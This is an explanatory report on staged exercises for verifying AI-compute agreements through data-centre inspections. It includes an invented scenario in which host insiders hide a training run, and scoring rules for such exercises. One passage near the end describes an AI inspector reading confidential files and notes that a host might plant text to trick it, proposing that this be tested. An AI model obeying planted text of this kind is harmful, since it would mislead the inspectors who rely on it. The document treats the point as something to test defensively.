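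Published estimates of how long verification will take to be ready differ because they cover different things. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately if hosts let them in. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of a plan for joint US–China regulation, gives one to two years for technology that works without trust between the two sides. Harack and colleagues allow about five years for verifying rules on data-centre computing. A first exercise should therefore rely on methods inspectors can already use and include newer devices only to test them.

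### Four stages

| Stage | Where it happens | Main reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | A meeting room | Finds gaps in the rules before anyone buys equipment |
| Practice challenge inspection by one government | Its own data centre | Shows the host what it has to protect |
| Joint exercise between two states | One site in each state | Shows whether each side accepts the other's instruments and secrecy rules |
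| Multinational field exercise | A large site | Shows whether travel, translation, equipment and negotiation work together |

Players in a tabletop exercise could start by agreeing on definitions. If a rule bans training, for instance, they would have to decide whether it also bans fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model with a little extra training. They would also have to decide what counts as one site when several campuses run parts of the same job.

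Rivals can hold a tabletop exercise without opening a sensitive building. In October 1998, Americans and Russians spent six days on one in Snezhinsk, Russia, to prepare for test-ban inspections. According to *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise*, they wanted to find ambiguous clauses in the treaty and evaluate the inspectors' strategy. The United States and China could hold a similar exercise on data centre inspections long before either would let the other's inspectors into a server hall.

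The second stage exposes real secrets to risk but admits no foreigners. A government research cluster would be a good site, because a mistake there would not cut off paying customers. Governments could also practise during checks they already have a reason to make. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using export-control checks to test methods for later AI agreements.

The joint exercise should probably start among allies, since even Britain and the United States quarrelled over who could test which device. Rivals could also take part later. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The multinational exercise comes last because it costs the most, and organisers can find many faults more cheaply beforehand, as the CTBTO did before its exercise in Jordan.

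The stages would have to overlap. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change on cycles of six to 24 months, so a scenario that took two years to write, as Jordan's did, could be out of date by the first day of the exercise. One possible timetable would have the tabletop within three months, national exercises soon after, a joint exercise within a year and a multinational one in the second year. This timetable is faster than any of the earlier programmes and is plausible only if the first exercises are small. Several governments could save time by running the same script in parallel and comparing results, much as Daley suggests.

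### An invented exercise

The exercise below is an illustration. Nobody has run it, and its numbers are invented.

A government offers a research data centre with 2,560 chips, in 40 racks of 64. Slow links connect the racks. The site is allowed to run finished models but not to train new ones. A fictional neighbour says that an informant has described a secret training run, and requests an inspection.

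A control team that belongs to neither side prepares the site. It connects four racks with fast cables and uses them to train a small, harmless model on public text for ten days:

256 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations per second × 864,000 seconds ≈ 8.8 × 10^22 operations

That is less than a tenth of the draft treaty's 10^24 cap, but it breaks this site's rule. Three people on the host's side know about the training and have to hide it. Their colleagues do not know, as might happen in a real company. The inspectors know only that a run may contain a violation.

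The control team also gives the host a list of ten invented secrets to protect, such as a customer's name, the size of a model and the date of a planned upgrade. Invented secrets do no harm if they leak, and the organisers can count how many the inspectors learned.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 days before | Devices start recording each rack's power use and hashes of all traffic in and out of the building |
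| 0 | The host learns of the request |
| 12 | The inspectors arrive and begin watching the gates |
| 24 | The inspectors enter |
| 24–36 | They count chips and trace cables |
| 36–72 | They open racks, compare records and interview staff |
| 72 | They leave |
| 96 | Each side hands in its report |

In the first run, the three insiders use the hours before the inspectors arrive to remove the fast cables from the four racks, so that these look like all the others. They also falsify the job log to show the four racks answering users' requests. If they had left the cables in place, inspectors who opened eight racks at random would have had a 61 per cent chance of finding at least one rack with the cables in it.

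The inspectors now have to notice that the log does not match the other records. Training makes many chips draw power in large, coordinated peaks, according to IFP, while answering users tends to draw less power and to draw it more evenly. The power readings therefore give the inspectors a reason to ask about the four racks.

They can then use the method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which requires a host to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic. The host cannot, because the answers that the four racks supposedly sent to users never left the building. In a harder version, the insiders could smooth the power peaks and send fake answers while the training ran.

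The script should also include a dispute. For example, the host could say that one of the four racks holds hospital records and refuse to open it. The inspectors can spend hours arguing, or they can ask for another kind of proof, such as a check of that rack's traffic that reveals no patient data. The control team times the dispute and steps in only if it puts real equipment or data at risk.

The second run has the same accusation, time limit and list of secrets, but no training takes place. The control team adds two innocent problems: a faulty network card that makes some hashes fail to match, and a permitted job that produces power peaks. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends this kind of testing to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them.

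A different team of inspectors should do the second run, because the first team would already know the building. The organisers should not reveal that exactly one run contains a violation, since anyone who knew the first result could then work out the second. Using two teams makes the results harder to compare, because one team may be better at inspecting. Later exercises could address this by changing which team inspects the run with the violation.

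### How to score it

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Violations found | Whether inspectors identified the right racks and dates, and with what evidence |
| False alarms | Innocent faults or jobs that they reported as violations |
| Hours lost | The length of each dispute, and how many inspectors it kept from working |
| Secrets lost | How many of the ten secrets outside analysts can reconstruct |
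| Cost to operations | Chip-hours lost, staff time and interruptions to users |

The inspectors should also record how likely they think it is that the site broke the rule. If they put it at 80 per cent in the first run and 20 per cent in the second, they have learned something, even if they would not make a formal accusation in either case.

Analysts would count the lost secrets by studying the inspectors' notes and data and asking the inspectors what they remember. They should combine the material from both runs, because details that are harmless separately may reveal something together. A second group of analysts should try to guess the same secrets from public information alone. If the first group works out four secrets and the second works out three of those four, the inspections probably gave away only one.

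The inspection may disrupt operations only slightly. If the inspectors take eight racks out of service for two hours each, the site loses 1,024 chip-hours, or about 0.6 per cent of what it could supply in 72 hours. A single careless disconnection could still set a user's work back by days, so the organisers should record interruptions separately from lost chip-hours.

Adding the five measures into one score would be a mistake, because governments need to see the size of the trade-off between finding violations and protecting secrets. Letting inspectors read everything on the site could reveal every violation but would also expose the host's secrets, while locking them out would hide both.

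Two correct verdicts would be weak evidence of skill, because a team guessing at random would get both right a quarter of the time. Over three such pairs, the chance that it would get all six right is below 2 per cent. The first exercises will therefore be more useful for finding faults than for measuring how often inspectors succeed.

### Two separate reports

Each side should write its report before it reads the other's or learns what the control team planted. Otherwise, inspectors who hear about the four racks may wrongly remember having suspected them all along. The host should also list the secrets it thinks it lost before the analysts reveal which ones they reconstructed. If it believes it protected all ten but lost four, it learns that its staff can miss leaks.

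A joint report would probably leave out the most embarrassing details, because both sides would have to accept the wording. The two governments' joint paper on the UK–Norway exercises, for example, was less frank than VERTIC's separate account. If the host and the inspectors write separate reports, organisers can compare both with the control team's log when the two sides disagree. The host may describe a delay as a short safety check, for instance, while the inspectors describe it as four hours of obstruction.

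The sides should agree on publication rules beforehand, as in Lucid's project. Full publication could teach a violator how to cheat. Daley suggests that a trusted panel handle the most sensitive tests, keeping the methods secret but publishing the conclusions and their uncertainty.

### Inspectors, operators and hosts

A team for the invented exercise might have 12 people: an experienced arms inspector as leader, an interpreter, four data-centre technicians, two network engineers, two hardware security specialists and two machine-learning engineers. Most of the first day's work is counting and tracing, which technicians can do well.

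The machine-learning engineers would be the hardest to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The gap is manageable for a single exercise, because two engineers at $1 million a year each would cost about $230,000 for six weeks, far less than the hardware. A permanent inspectorate would have to compete with industry every year, and if it copied the OPCW's seven-year limit on service, it would also lose people just as they became experienced.

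Companies could lend engineers, but hosts would reasonably object to a rival's employees in their server halls. Universities and government institutes are safer sources of staff, but IFP writes that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, even by some optimistic measures. A single exercise with two inspection teams, a control team and analysts could employ most of them. Cankaya reported that mainland China had essentially no community working on verification for AI treaties at the time of the Berkeley workshop, so a joint exercise with China would have to begin with training.

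AI systems could read some of the host's confidential files for the inspectors. IFP describes an AI inspector that would examine the files, give a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached" and then have its memory wiped. The host might plant text in the files to trick the AI, so the control team should try planting such text in an exercise before anyone relies on the method.

Cloud operators would have to help, because they run many of the largest sites and know how to open a rack without stopping other work. Some people in the industry want this kind of preparation. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed rules because a company that slowed down alone could fall behind less cautious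 rivals. Admitting inspectors would still be harder than signing a letter, and a company would want to know who pays if an inspection interrupts service to its customers.

National AI institutes could organise the first exercises and provide some of the players. IFP warns that heavy American involvement might make other governments trust the technology less, although it thinks speed matters more at this stage. In a joint exercise, the partner should be able to examine the devices from the start, because it will later have to trust their readings.

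### What politics allows in late 2026

The United States and China have begun discussing AI risks, but neither has agreed to admit the other's inspectors. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the next exchange was due by November. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, each government should have a way to alert the other quickly if something goes badly wrong with one of its own models. On 17 November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

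A warning channel depends on what each government chooses to tell the other, so it is much weaker than an inspection. The two governments could still use it to plan a tabletop exercise. IFP recommends that the two countries use the dialogue to discuss which verification technologies they would accept, and whether they would audit each other or bring in a third party.

President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards on 29 September, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The standards include independent audits, which could get companies used to outside examiners. But a company that volunteers for an audit has not agreed to an inspection at another state's request.

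Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has given the European Commission the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine the companies that provide them. These powers cover companies that do business in the EU, but they do not give the Commission a right to inspect data centres in other countries.

Any early exercise would therefore need the host's consent. A government can still carry out the first two stages, a tabletop exercise and an inspection of its own data centre, without asking anyone abroad.
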